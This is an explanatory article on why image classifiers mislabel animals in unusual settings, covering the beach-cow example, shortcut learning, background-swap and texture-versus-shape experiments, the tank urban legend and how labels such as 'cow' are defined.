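# Cows and other unusual pictures that image classifiers get wrong

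## What image classifiers do, and the cows they got wrong

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and scores each label on a fixed list. Biologists run classifiers on photographs from wildlife cameras, doctors try them on medical scans, and museums use them to make collections searchable. Some classifiers match human experts on pictures that resemble the ones they learned from, but on other pictures they can fail in ways that hardly any person would. In the standard example, a classifier that labels a cow in a mountain meadow with near certainty may miss a cow on a beach, probably because its training pictures showed cows in their usual surroundings.

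### How a picture becomes a list of scores

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers. A picture 299 pixels square, a common input size in the late 2010s, has three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers in all. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function to the results. The last layer produces one raw score per label. The weights, often many millions of them, determine which patterns of pixels raise or lower each label's score.

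Take an invented example: a cow recogniser with four labels (cow, sheep, horse and dog), whose makers trained it mostly on cows standing on grass. Suppose that a photograph of a cow in a meadow produces the raw scores 5, 2, 1 and 0. A formula named softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

score for label k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3) + exp(z_4)]

Here z_k is the raw score for label k. The invented recogniser ends up with 0.93 for cow, 0.05 for sheep, 0.02 for horse and less than 0.01 for dog. Engineers call such a score the classifier's confidence in the label. A confidence of 0.93 means that the raw score for cow was well above the other three, not that 93 out of 100 such pictures show cows. A tester has to measure how often the label is right at that level of confidence.

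The program learns its weights through training. Each training picture has the right label, usually attached by a person. The program computes its confidence p in that label and a penalty, called the loss, equal to −ln p. A confidence of 0.93 in the right label gives a loss of 0.07, and a confidence of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. It shifts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the procedure with the next batch of pictures, often many thousands of times.

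In this procedure, a classifier can lower its loss by using any pattern of pixels that helps predict the label, whether or not the pattern is part of the animal. Such a pattern can be a shortcut, which is a feature, such as grass, that predicts the label in the training pictures but not in general.

To test a classifier, researchers usually collect one large set of pictures, set aside a random part of it, train on the rest and count the right answers on the part set aside. If the test pictures and all future pictures come at random from the same source, accuracy on the test is an unbiased estimate of accuracy in use. That source is the training distribution, the mix of subjects, settings, cameras and lighting from which the training pictures came.

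Suppose 19 in 20 of the invented recogniser's cow pictures show grass. A random test set with 200 cows will then contain about 190 on grass and 10 elsewhere. A recogniser that got every cow on grass right and every other cow wrong would still score about 95% on cows, but that score wouldn't predict how well it would do in winter on a farm that keeps its herd in a barn.

Sara Beery, a computer scientist who works on wildlife monitoring, told students in a 2024 lecture at MIT that the assumption that training and test data have the same distribution is "never true in the real world". Seasons change, manufacturers update cameras, and rare categories become common. She considered simple categorisation on ImageNet, a classic collection of labelled pictures, mostly solved. But she warned that off-the-shelf tools split pictures into training and test sets at random by default, which often gives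 users falsely high expectations.

### One label or many

The invented recogniser is a one-label classifier. Under softmax, one label's score can rise only if others fall, which suits a task where each picture shows one thing. Most photographs show several things, and for these, companies sell taggers, which are classifiers that can give a picture many labels. A tagger usually scores each label separately, with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This formula would turn the raw scores from the meadow picture into 0.99 for cow, 0.88 for sheep, 0.73 for horse and 0.50 for dog. A real tagger would have learned different raw scores, but the example shows that softmax scores and tagger scores can't be compared directly.

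A classifier that scores each label separately, unlike a softmax classifier, can give two contradictory labels scores near 100%. Steward (2023), a talk about the Harvard Art Museums' experiments with commercial taggers titled *An AI, a Curator, and an Elephant Walk into a Museum…*, described a photograph that software from the company Clarifai labeled "dusk" at 97.2% and "dawn" at 97%.

The lists can be very long. Clarifai advertises a general tagger with over 11,000 concepts, including moods and themes. A 2022 version, *general-image-recognition-vit*, learned roughly 10,000 concepts from 20 million pictures. Each picture had several concepts, and some concepts had far more examples than others. The sample output in Clarifai's *Image as Input*, a page for programmers, gives a single picture "statue" at 0.996, "sculpture" at 0.994, "architecture" at 0.991, "travel" at 0.988 and, a little lower,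 "no person" at 0.981. With so many labels near the top of the scale, the order of the first few depends on tiny differences. A label missing from a tagger's output may still have scored high, since its absence shows only that it fell below some cut-off.

A fixed list of categories makes a classifier simple to train and score, but it limits the program to categories that somebody thought of beforehand. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text, can label a picture in their own words. Conti (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open World Image Classifiers*, tested 13 of them on 10 collections of pictures without giving them a list. They did better than earlier methods that worked without a list, but worse than a model that chose from fixed categories. Kisel (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, notes that people increasingly use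 such models to classify images, including images of dangerous species, and that studies comparing them with older classifiers reach conflicting conclusions depending on how they set up the test.

### Three photographs of cows

The cow on the beach comes from the opening figure of *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018), a paper about wildlife cameras. The figure shows three photographs of cows, each with the top five labels that Clarifai's online tagger gave it.

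| Photograph | Labels for the animal, with confidence | Labels for the scene | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cow in an Alpine pasture | cow 0.99, mammal 0.98 | grass and pasture, both 0.99 | no person 0.98 |
| B: cow by the sea | none | beach, seashore and outdoors, all 0.97; water 0.98 | no person 0.99 |
| C: cow by the sea | mammal 0.96 | beach and water, both 0.94 | two 0.94, no person 0.97 |

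The labels for B describe the scene quite well but omit the cow. The most specific label for the cow in C is "mammal". According to the paper's caption, the cow in B was not detected and the one in C was poorly classified.

This is good evidence that a commercial tagger, around 2018, could recognize a cow in a pasture but leave "cow" out of its top labels for a cow at the seaside. It is weaker evidence for almost every other conclusion people have drawn from it. Only five labels are shown per picture, and the fifth label for B scored 0.97, so "cow" could have come sixth at 0.96. Such scores would be normal for a tagger, though impossible for a softmax classifier, whose scores must add up to 1. A customer who kept every label above 0.9 might then have found the cow.

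Three photographs also can't show how often the tagger misses a cow by the sea, which could be one time in ten or nine in ten, or how many pasture pictures it gets wrong. They don't isolate the cause either, because photographs of different cows may differ in distance, pose and light as well as background. A cleaner test would put the same cow, at the same size, in front of a meadow and then in front of a beach.

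The explanation that the tagger had learned from cows on grass is very plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it. Harvard Art Museums' *About the AI Explorer*, which introduces the museums' public collection of machine-made tags, describes all the services it uses, including Clarifai, as black boxes with undisclosed algorithms and training sets. Beery and colleagues cited the figure only to support their remark that vision software "anecdotally" does poorly on pictures from a new source. They devoted the rest of the paper to a controlled experiment with wildlife cameras.

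### Sheep in empty fields

If scenery can make a classifier miss an animal, it can presumably also make the classifier report one that isn't there. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a review article, paired the beach cow with an example of this opposite error, in which software captioned a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

In a well-known demonstration in March 2018, Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics who writes the blog AI Weirdness, gave landscape photographs to Microsoft Azure's computer vision service, which returns captions and tags. It reported sheep in a field that had none, which Shane confirmed by zooming in and inspecting every speck. It also tagged sheep in a second picture, where she knew there had been sheep nearby but none in the frame. She found that the service added sheep every time she gave it a landscape of this type.

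Then she looked at pictures of real sheep and goats in odd places. The classifier labeled sheep as cats when they were indoors and as dogs when they were on a leash or in a person's arms. It sometimes labeled sheep in water as birds or polar bears. It labeled sheep painted orange as flowers, and goats in trees as birds or possibly giraffes.

The science magazine Nautilus brought the story to a wider public with its reprint, *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018). The article collects funny mistakes but does not count the pictures the software got right. Shane also mentions that she mostly used a different program, NeuralTalk2, for the Twitter thread where she gathered many of the examples, so the mistakes cannot all be safely attributed to Microsoft's software. Her explanation is that the software had learned "sheep" as a kind of treeless grassiness. Like the explanation for the cows,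 this fits what happened but is unconfirmed, because Microsoft's training pictures are not open to inspection.

The tagger missed cows, but it also reported sheep in an empty field. Together, these errors suggest that it uses scenery as evidence for the label, and that this evidence can outweigh the absence of the animal. Caution about animals in poor or unusual photographs could explain the missed cows, but it would not lead the tagger to report sheep that weren't there.

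Seven years later, in *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) found the same pair of errors in much more capable software. They began with 50 easy yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph, then changed the object but kept the photographs and the right answers. For a country scene with a cow in it, "Is there a truck?" became "Is there a sheep?", and the answer was still no. For a baseball field, a question about a bat became a question about a vehicle, which was also there. Four vision-language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, scored between 96 and 100 on the easy questions and between 58 and 61 on the altered ones. These are F1 scores, which combine how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. Random guessing would score about 50 on these questions.

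The authors attribute the drop to the clash between object and scene, since the photographs had not changed. This conclusion is a little hasty, because a sheep looks more like a cow than a truck does, and the vehicle may have been harder to make out than the bat. Their larger test, with 2,000 questions on 1,000 photographs, addresses part of this concern. GPT-5 found 94% of large objects on an older set of ordinary questions and 84% on the new set, so small size cannot explain the whole drop. Its overall F1 on the new set was 79. It found 71% of the objects that were present and correctly ruled out 89% of those that were absent, so it missed objects more often than it invented them.

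*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) used edited photographs and comes closer to a controlled test than the three cow pictures. It placed objects in natural scenes that suited them to varying degrees and asked vision-language models to name them. Scenes that suited the object helped the models, and scenes that clashed with it distracted them. So the problem with the beach cow was not limited to 2018, although a drop from 94% to 84% is a much milder failure than tagging a picture "seashore" and missing the cow.

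### Cows kept for cheese

An image classifier cannot tell whether a cow's milk goes into cheese, because no photograph shows what becomes of the milk. Of two cows of the same breed in the same barn, one may supply a cheesemaker and the other a bottling plant, and no program could sort them by looking. An error on a cheesemaker's cows must therefore come either from something visible, such as a breed or coat that was rare in the training pictures or a setting like a milking parlour, or from a label that the program learned by association.

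The Harvard Art Museums' records contain an example of such an association. The museums have run commercial taggers over their collection for years, and by October 2026 they had processed more than 500,000 images and gathered over 120 million machine-made annotations, according to a talk listed in the programme of the museum conference MCN (2026). One of the images is *Cattle on road near Falls Village, Connecticut*, a black-and-white photograph by Lyonel Feininger from the 1940s or 1950s. In 2019, a tagger from the company Imagga gave it the tags "cow" and "cattle" with scores of 100 out of 100, "dairy" with 99.5, "milk" with 37.3 and "cheese" with 11.3.

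This is hardly a failure. Imagga tells its customers that a tag with a confidence below 30 is more likely to be irrelevant, and suggests discarding tags below 15 to 20, or below 30 for stricter results. Either cut-off removes the cheese tag. The stricter one keeps the milk tag and "beef", which scored 39.8. If these tags were treated as findings about the herd, they would imply that it was kept for both milk and meat, and slightly more for meat.

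More likely, the words appear together in the data Imagga's software learned from. People who write keywords for a picture of a cow may well add "milk" and "cheese", and a tagger that learns from such keywords will attach them to other pictures of cows. Steward noticed that Imagga's tags for other objects in the museums' collection also often go beyond what a picture depicts, adding words for its purpose or for the experience of eating the fruit in a still life. This explanation remains a guess because Imagga, like the rest, does not disclose its training pictures.

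The tags also vary a lot from one cow picture to the next. For a second picture, the Harvard Art Museums list "cheese" from Imagga at only 7.5 and "dairy" at 26.7, while Microsoft's tagger gave "sheep" 84.1 and "dairy cow" 75.6. For a third, another Feininger photograph titled *Cows*, the museums list "dog" as Clarifai's highest tag, at 99.2, with "cow" at 96.6. The photograph may include a dog, but this is unclear from the record, and a list of tags without the picture proves very little about errors.

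There appears to be no documented case of a classifier failing specifically on cows kept for cheese. The nearest research deals with barns. In *A Model Generalization Study in Localizing Indoor Cows with COw LOcalization (COLO)*, Das, Ferreira and Chen (2024) studied how well programs that find cows in pictures of indoor free-stall housing carry over to other camera angles and lighting, which are differences a camera can record. The cow in the Alpine pasture, which the tagger scored at 0.99, may herself have given milk for cheese.

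### Two kinds of unusual picture

The picture of the cow on the beach is an out-of-distribution input, meaning its subject or setting is unlike those in the training pictures. Unusual subjects and unusual settings need separate names because the software should respond to them differently.

A new-setting input shows something on the label list in a setting or form that was rare in training, such as a cow on a beach, a sheep on a leash or a sheep painted orange. The right label exists, and the classifier ought to give it. A new-subject input shows something for which the classifier has no label, so any label it gives is wrong. Beery and colleagues made the same distinction when they planned their wildlife experiment. They tested the software on species it had been trained on, in front of unfamiliar backgrounds, and left other species for later work.

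Softmax can give a wrong label high confidence when a picture's subject isn't on the list. If the invented cow recogniser were shown a llama, its raw scores might be −3 for cow, −1 for sheep, −4 for horse and −4 for dog. All four are lower than any raw score from the meadow picture, which might suggest that nothing on the list fits. But the four confidences must add up to 1, so "sheep" gets 0.81. A tagger's formula would give "sheep" 0.27 and each of the other labels less than 0.05, so a sensible cut-off would leave the llama without a label.

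Taggers can make this kind of mistake too. Steward told his audience about a red stone cylinder seal, thousands of years old and carved with a herringbone pattern, that three of the museums' services identified as pork.

Neither description quite fits Shane's empty fields. A field without animals would be a new subject for the invented recogniser, which has labels only for animals. But Microsoft's tagger had labels for grass and fields, and a green hillside was probably among the more familiar things it could be shown. It wrongly tagged sheep in an ordinary setting because the animal that usually appeared there was missing. A builder who guards only against strange-looking pictures will not catch such errors.

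Pictures that somebody has altered on purpose to deceive a classifier are a different problem again. In her lecture Beery started with a photograph of a pig that a classifier labelled "pig" with 91% confidence. An attacker adds to it a faint pattern that looks like random noise. In fact the attacker has computed the pattern from the classifier's own weights, by searching for the change δ that

maximises the confidence in a chosen wrong label for the picture x + δ, while no pixel changes by more than ε

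with ε so small that a person sees no difference. The classifier may then call the pig an airliner, sometimes with more confidence than it had in the pig. Some attacks work in the open: a specially designed sticker beside a banana turns the label into "toaster", and a 3D-printed turtle with the right surface texture comes out as a rifle from most angles.

Such attacks and the beach cow both exploit features that predict the label but aren't part of the object. The defences differ. Training against an attacker means deciding beforehand which changes the attacker may make, for instance no more than ε per pixel, and then training on the worst of them. As Beery pointed out, most changes in the real world do not have that structure. A beach replaces most of the pixels in the picture, and nobody chose it to fool the software.

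## Why gaps in the training pictures lead to wrong answers

Training rewards any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not it belongs to the animal, because the program has only one number to reduce, the average loss:

average loss = (1/N) × [(−ln p_1) + (−ln p_2) + … + (−ln p_N)]

Here N is the number of training pictures and p_i is the classifier's confidence in the right label for picture i. Every picture has the same weight, so a group that makes up one picture in forty supplies only a fortieth of the terms in the sum.

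### A rule that ignores the cow

Suppose the invented cow recogniser is trained on 10,000 pictures. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat sheep, horse and dog as a single label, "no cow".

| Invented training set | On grass | Off grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| No cow | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |

The rule "grass means cow" correctly classifies 4,750 pictures with cows and 4,500 without, or 92.5% of the total. It misses all 250 cows that aren't on grass and reports a cow in 500 grassy pictures that have none. The rule would also score about 92.5% on a test set drawn at random from the same source.

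A classifier that used only the presence of grass would minimize its average loss by giving "cow" a confidence of 4,750/5,250, or 0.90, for pictures with grass and 250/4,750, or 0.05, for those without. Its average loss would be 0.26, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that always gave both labels 0.5, so using grass alone removes more than 60% of the loss.

The remaining loss pushes the classifier to use the animal as well, since each missed cow has a loss of 2.9. If the classifier could recognise the animal perfectly, using grass would not reduce its loss any further. But suppose the animal's shape points it to the right label in only 10 pictures out of 11, whatever the setting. Its loss would then be 0.30 using shape alone and 0.14 using shape and grass together. Even a classifier that had already learned what cows look like could therefore halve its loss by also learning about grass.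 Researchers call this shortcut learning.

### Weighing the animal against the setting

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, shows how much the setting can matter. It multiplies the odds on "cow" before looking at the picture by the strength of each piece of evidence:

odds on cow = prior odds × evidence from shape × evidence from setting

Half of the invented pictures show cows, so the prior odds are even. In one picture, the animal's shape favours "cow" by 10 to 1. Grass appears in 95% of the cow pictures and 10% of the others, so its presence favours "cow" by 9.5 to 1 and its absence counts against "cow" by 18 to 1.

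On grass: 1 × 10 × 9.5 = 95, a confidence of 95/96, or 99%

Off grass: 1 × 10 × 1/18 = 0.56, a confidence of 0.56/1.56, or 36%

Off grass, the classifier's confidence that the same animal is a cow drops from near certainty to 36%, so "no cow" becomes the more likely answer. For pictures from this collection, 36% is correct, because among the off-grass training pictures with an equally cow-like animal, about 227 show cows and 409 show something else. It would be wrong for pictures with a different mix of animals. In a barn where half the animals are cows, the right confidence would be 91%.

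The prior odds depend on how common each label was in training. If there were one cow picture for every nine others, and everything else stayed the same, the confidence in "cow" would fall to 91% on grass and 6% off it. In an unusual setting, both the setting and the label's rarity in training therefore lower the confidence in a rare label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes a network that looked for pneumonia in X-rays and used label frequency as part of a shortcut. It had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token on the scan. Combining this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital gave reasonably good predictions, but the network did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

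The calculation assumes that shape and setting are independent once the label is known, but in real pictures tall grass hides a cow's legs, and a picture taken in a barn may show only her head. The calculation also treats all settings without grass as one. If none of the 250 off-grass cows stood on a beach, the training pictures don't determine what the network's confidence should be for a beach picture, but it will still produce a number. Training also adjusts the network's weights rather than counting frequencies, so the result may not match Bayes' rule.

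The result depends most on the assumed ratio of 10 to 1. That ratio might suit a distant or half-hidden cow. For a cow in plain view, the shape might favour "cow" by 1,000 to 1, and Bayes' rule then gives a 98% probability of "cow" even when the cow isn't on grass. A classifier that misses such a cow must be giving the animal too little weight.

### Why the easier cue can win

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a cue's predictivity, or how well it predicts the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In artificial data with two cues, they fixed the predictivity of one at 90%, made the other less predictive, and then amplified the less predictive cue. With enough amplification, networks relied on that cue more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and in some cases more than on the more predictive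 cue. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

They then drew pictures with a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape predicted the label. A standard network, ResNet-18, tended to rely more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable predictor. This is relevant to the cow because grass covers more pixels than the animal in most farm photographs.

The same team also trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds pictured against water or land. The bird itself predicted the label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than it would have for a Bayes-optimal classifier. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or taking out its colour improved accuracy on these birds. The network therefore relied on the background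 more than Bayes' rule justifies, which also makes a cow on a beach harder to classify correctly.

A network can learn to rely on one part of a picture and ignore another that is just as informative. In a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), each example joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 always came with a truck, so either half was enough to get every label right. None of the networks that Shah's team trained used the photograph, and replacing it did not change their answers. However, using a method that ranks the features a network learns and treats the top ones as the most important, the 2026 work reports finding networks that do use the photograph.

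The features that are easiest for a network to learn can be either fine or coarse details. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, also from 2026, looked at tasks where most of the information is in the texture. It found that networks learned from a few low-frequency components, which are smooth, gradual changes across the picture, even though the many high-frequency components predicted the label better.

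The number of pictures behind each cue matters too. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed simplified networks without the non-linear step between layers. In their analysis the error that remains for each feature shrinks with training time t in proportion to

e^(−ηλt)

where η sets the size of the training steps and λ is larger for features that belong to larger groups of pictures. To take invented values, if λ for grass is ten times λ for the animal's shape, then training will have removed only about 21% of the error for shape by the time it has removed 90% for grass.

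Lim and colleagues found that the large groups' features keep more influence than shape even after training has finished, because the pictures within each group vary. A network can still fit the rare training pictures almost perfectly and then misclassify new ones of the same kind. The makers of the invented recogniser might find that it labels all 250 off-grass cows in their training set correctly, but that would not show whether it will recognise the next cow in a barn. The mathematics covers only the simplified networks, but experiments with ResNet-18 agreed with it. Those experiments used Waterbirds, where 95% of the birds of each kind appear in their usual setting.

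### Whether more pictures would help

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network will give up a shortcut. They treat learning as a search for the cheapest description of the labels:

total cost = cost of describing the rule + N × average loss under the rule

A simple rule such as "grass means cow" costs little to describe but leaves some loss on every picture. A rule based on the animal costs more to describe and leaves less. The animal rule becomes cheaper overall once

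N > (extra cost of describing the animal rule) / (loss saved per picture)

With invented numbers, if the animal rule needs 3,000 more units than the grass rule but saves 0.2 units per picture, the recogniser switches to it at 15,000 pictures. The invented recogniser has only 10,000, so it would keep using grass. Its makers could collect 5,000 more pictures of the same kind, or more varied pictures in which grass predicts the label less well. With more varied pictures, the animal rule would save more per picture, so the recogniser would need fewer pictures to switch.

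The team tested the theory on handwritten digits. Networks had to classify each digit as smaller or greater than 5, and could use its shape, its colour (easy but misleading) or a small watermark at the edge of the picture. Each source of pictures had its own set of watermark patterns. As the number of training pictures grew, networks switched from using colour to using shape at about the sizes the theory predicted. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations.

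In the watermark experiments, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at a middling number of pictures and then fell, because networks with more data learned the watermarks. By analogy, a huge collection from the same few farms might teach a recogniser those farms' fences and feeding troughs, although digits with coloured ink are very different from photographs. Marty and colleagues also assume that each candidate rule uses a separate cue, whereas their real networks blended cues near the switching points. Still, the theory offers a reason why shortcuts do not disappear when a collection merely gets bigger, as the 2020 review had already observed.

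### What happens when researchers swap the background

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tested three predictions of this explanation. Backgrounds alone should predict labels, changing the background should lower accuracy, and training on pictures whose backgrounds are unrelated to their labels should remove the dependence on backgrounds.

Researchers sorted pictures from ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and fish, with 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures per class. They then removed the objects and trained networks on the backgrounds alone. These networks labelled 40% to 50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing.

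For the main test, the researchers pasted each object onto a new background, either from another picture of the same class or from a picture of a random class. Both versions had the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of a misleading background. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes got 89.9% right with matching backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. The gap was 13 to 22 percentage points for all the networks trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on the full ImageNet. The researchers checked whether ImageNet's larger number of pictures or finer labels explained the smaller gap, and found no evidence for either.

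The paper's most quoted figure is 87.5%, the share of objects for which the researchers could find at least one background that led the network to give the background's label. This is a worst case, because they searched for backgrounds that caused errors, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary change of scene causes one.

Finally, they trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds. It scored 15% on backgrounds alone, barely above guessing, and did 17.3 points better than the ordinary network on objects with random backgrounds. This is the best evidence that the training pictures cause the dependence on backgrounds, because only the pairing of objects with backgrounds had changed.

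The newest test of this kind shows that later networks have the same weakness. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes into 1,137 scenes from which they had removed the original object. They ranked each pairing by how closely classifiers associate the pasted object's class with the removed object's class. Across 35 models, accuracy fell steadily from the most closely related pairings to the least, by 9 to 19 points in total. The decline also appeared in CLIP, a vision-language model.

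But in some scenes, more often human surroundings than nature, objects became easier to recognise as they became less related to the scene. The steady decline also depends on measuring relatedness by how classifiers arrange their classes. The curves looked different when Bersch and colleagues measured it by word meaning instead. A person's sense of what belongs on a beach may therefore be a poor guide to which backgrounds cause errors.

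They also looked inside one vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and combines the results. Sometimes many patches pointed to the right object but the final label was still wrong, because the network lost that information when it combined the patches. But in most of the extra errors with unrelated backgrounds, few patches pointed to the object at all.

### Texture and shape

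Grass is a texture, a pattern that repeats across a surface. A network that relies more on textures than on outlines would be especially likely to classify a picture of a cow by the grass around it instead of by the cow. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested for this reliance in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. In their best-known example, a cat with the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50 classified the picture as "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

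"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" (2019) reports a test of people and four convolutional networks, the type of image network then in general use. They were shown 1,280 pictures, from 16 categories, that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%.

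Next they repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The network's design was unchanged, so its earlier preference for texture must have come largely from the training pictures.

This was the accepted account for several years, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the mixed pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which favours texture, and that the people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which favours shape. They removed one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained.

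| Cue removed | Standard ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Texture, by smoothing | 80% of accuracy kept | not compared here |
| Overall shape, by shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of tiles | 83% kept | not compared here |
| Local shape, by shuffling a 6 × 6 grid of tiles | 28% kept | 76% kept |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, the small parts and contours of an object, and that better training reduces this reliance. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% under the finer shuffle. But some of the difference between 80% and 28% may arise because the smoothing and the shuffle were not equally strong. By the team's own measures, this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture in a picture, while the finer shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape.

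Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both sides. Many of the original mixed pictures are hard to recognise, and the ratio of shape to texture answers doesn't show how much a network recognises. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20%. They also think Burgert's team did not fully account for simple textures. In tests with their own cleaner pictures, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet identified 63% of textures and 46% of shapes.

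Researchers still disagree about whether these networks favour texture, and partly about where texture ends and local shape begins. For the invented recogniser, the answer matters less than it might seem, because patches of cowhide and turf are both local patterns. On either view, a network can classify many pictures correctly from such patterns while making little use of the animal's overall outline.

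### Confident labels from a tenth of the picture

Carter, Jain and colleagues at MIT tested how few pixels a network needs to label a picture (*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, 2020). They blanked out more and more of each picture, keeping the pixels that mattered most to the network's prediction, until only a small set remained that still produced the original label with high confidence. Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels clustered along the borders of the pictures, although the objects are usually near the middle. For a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate's edge and the table, and for a giant panda they included bamboo.

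The team kept 5% of the pixels in pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes. People could label only 19% of these reduced pictures, while the networks labeled them about as accurately as whole pictures.

This is weaker evidence of shortcuts than the background swaps. A network that can label a picture confidently from its border alone may still use the middle when it is given both. A network that was given the whole picture also helped choose the pixels, so the pattern of remaining pixels may itself reveal the label. In one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the researchers traced a cluster of pixels along the bottom border to the way their procedure broke ties.

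The experiment does show that a network's confidence is not evidence that it has used the object. MIT EECS's plain-language account, *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, quotes Carter calling this "a dataset problem". The patterns do predict the labels in these collections, so a test set drawn at random from the same collection cannot reveal that a network relies on them.

### The story of the tanks

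Long before the example of the cow on the beach, computer science teachers told another story about shortcuts, in which the US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. In the story, the network classifies every test picture correctly but fails in the field. Somebody notices that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

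The tank story probably never happened. The writer Gwern Branwen collected dozens of tellings for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original source. The tellings differ on the decade, the army, the number of photographs and whether the clue was clouds, shadows or the way the film was developed. The story most likely began with a question from the audience at a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. About half a century later, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending the talk and remarking that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed his suspicion.

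A similar story about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the pictures comes from a real study, but people misremember the study. The researchers built a bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people could detect the fault.

Branwen, whose arguments date from around 2017, accepts that biased collections cause errors but thinks the problem is overrated. Programmers routinely vary the brightness, colour and cropping of training pictures, which makes it hard for a classifier to learn a shortcut based on brightness. Large collections with a thousand classes come from many places and cameras, so few shortcuts work across all of them. Classifiers usually do worse on a new collection but don't fail completely. Branwen cites an older comparison in which a program trained to find cars in ImageNet scored 57% there and 36% on another collection. Branwen also argues that if biased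 training data often made systems useless, people would have plenty of real examples and wouldn't need a fictional one.

The experiments support part of this. Accuracy dropped by 6 to 22 points, which is serious but far from the total failure in the story. Networks trained on all of ImageNet depended less on backgrounds than those trained on nine classes, as we would expect from Branwen's argument, though nobody has shown why.

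The argument against brightness does not apply to grass, because nearly every brightened, cropped or flipped copy of a picture of a cow in a meadow will still show a meadow. Averages also hide the worst errors. The invented rule scores 92.5% overall but 0% on cows off grass. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also lists real cases that closely resemble the legend. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and a map of what the classifier was using showed that it relied on the bubbles and ignored the insects.

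Branwen also expects such problems to be self-limiting, because the mistakes a system makes in use become new training examples. This works only if somebody notices the mistakes. If the hypothetical recogniser reports a cow in an empty field, a farmer who goes to look will find the error, but if it misses a cow in a barn, there is no report to check.

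## Choosing the labels and collecting varied pictures

Collecting the missing pictures can fill gaps in the training set, but the makers of a classifier first have to decide what each label means. They can't tell how many pictures of cows are missing until they have decided which animals count as cows.

### What counts as a cow

Farmers use "cow" to mean an adult female that has had a calf, but most other people use it for any of the cattle in a field. The makers of the invented recogniser therefore need a written rule for whether calves, bulls, water buffalo and the plastic cow outside a steakhouse count as cows. The right rule depends on the job. A program that counts animals to be fed should include bulls and calves, but one that counts animals to be milked should not. Without a rule, everyone who labels pictures will apply their own, and the test won't reveal the inconsistency if the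 same people label the test pictures.

Choosing the labels also means deciding which animals to leave out. If there is no label for buffalo, the recogniser may give a buffalo the wrong label with high confidence, as it did with the llama.

ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-label version of ImageNet that researchers use most, has no "cow" label. The full list, in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, includes "ox", "water buffalo", "bison" and "oxcart". It also lacks the invented recogniser's other three labels, "sheep", "horse" and "dog". The closest labels are "ram" and "bighorn" for sheep, "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse) for horses, and 118 labels for particular kinds of dog.

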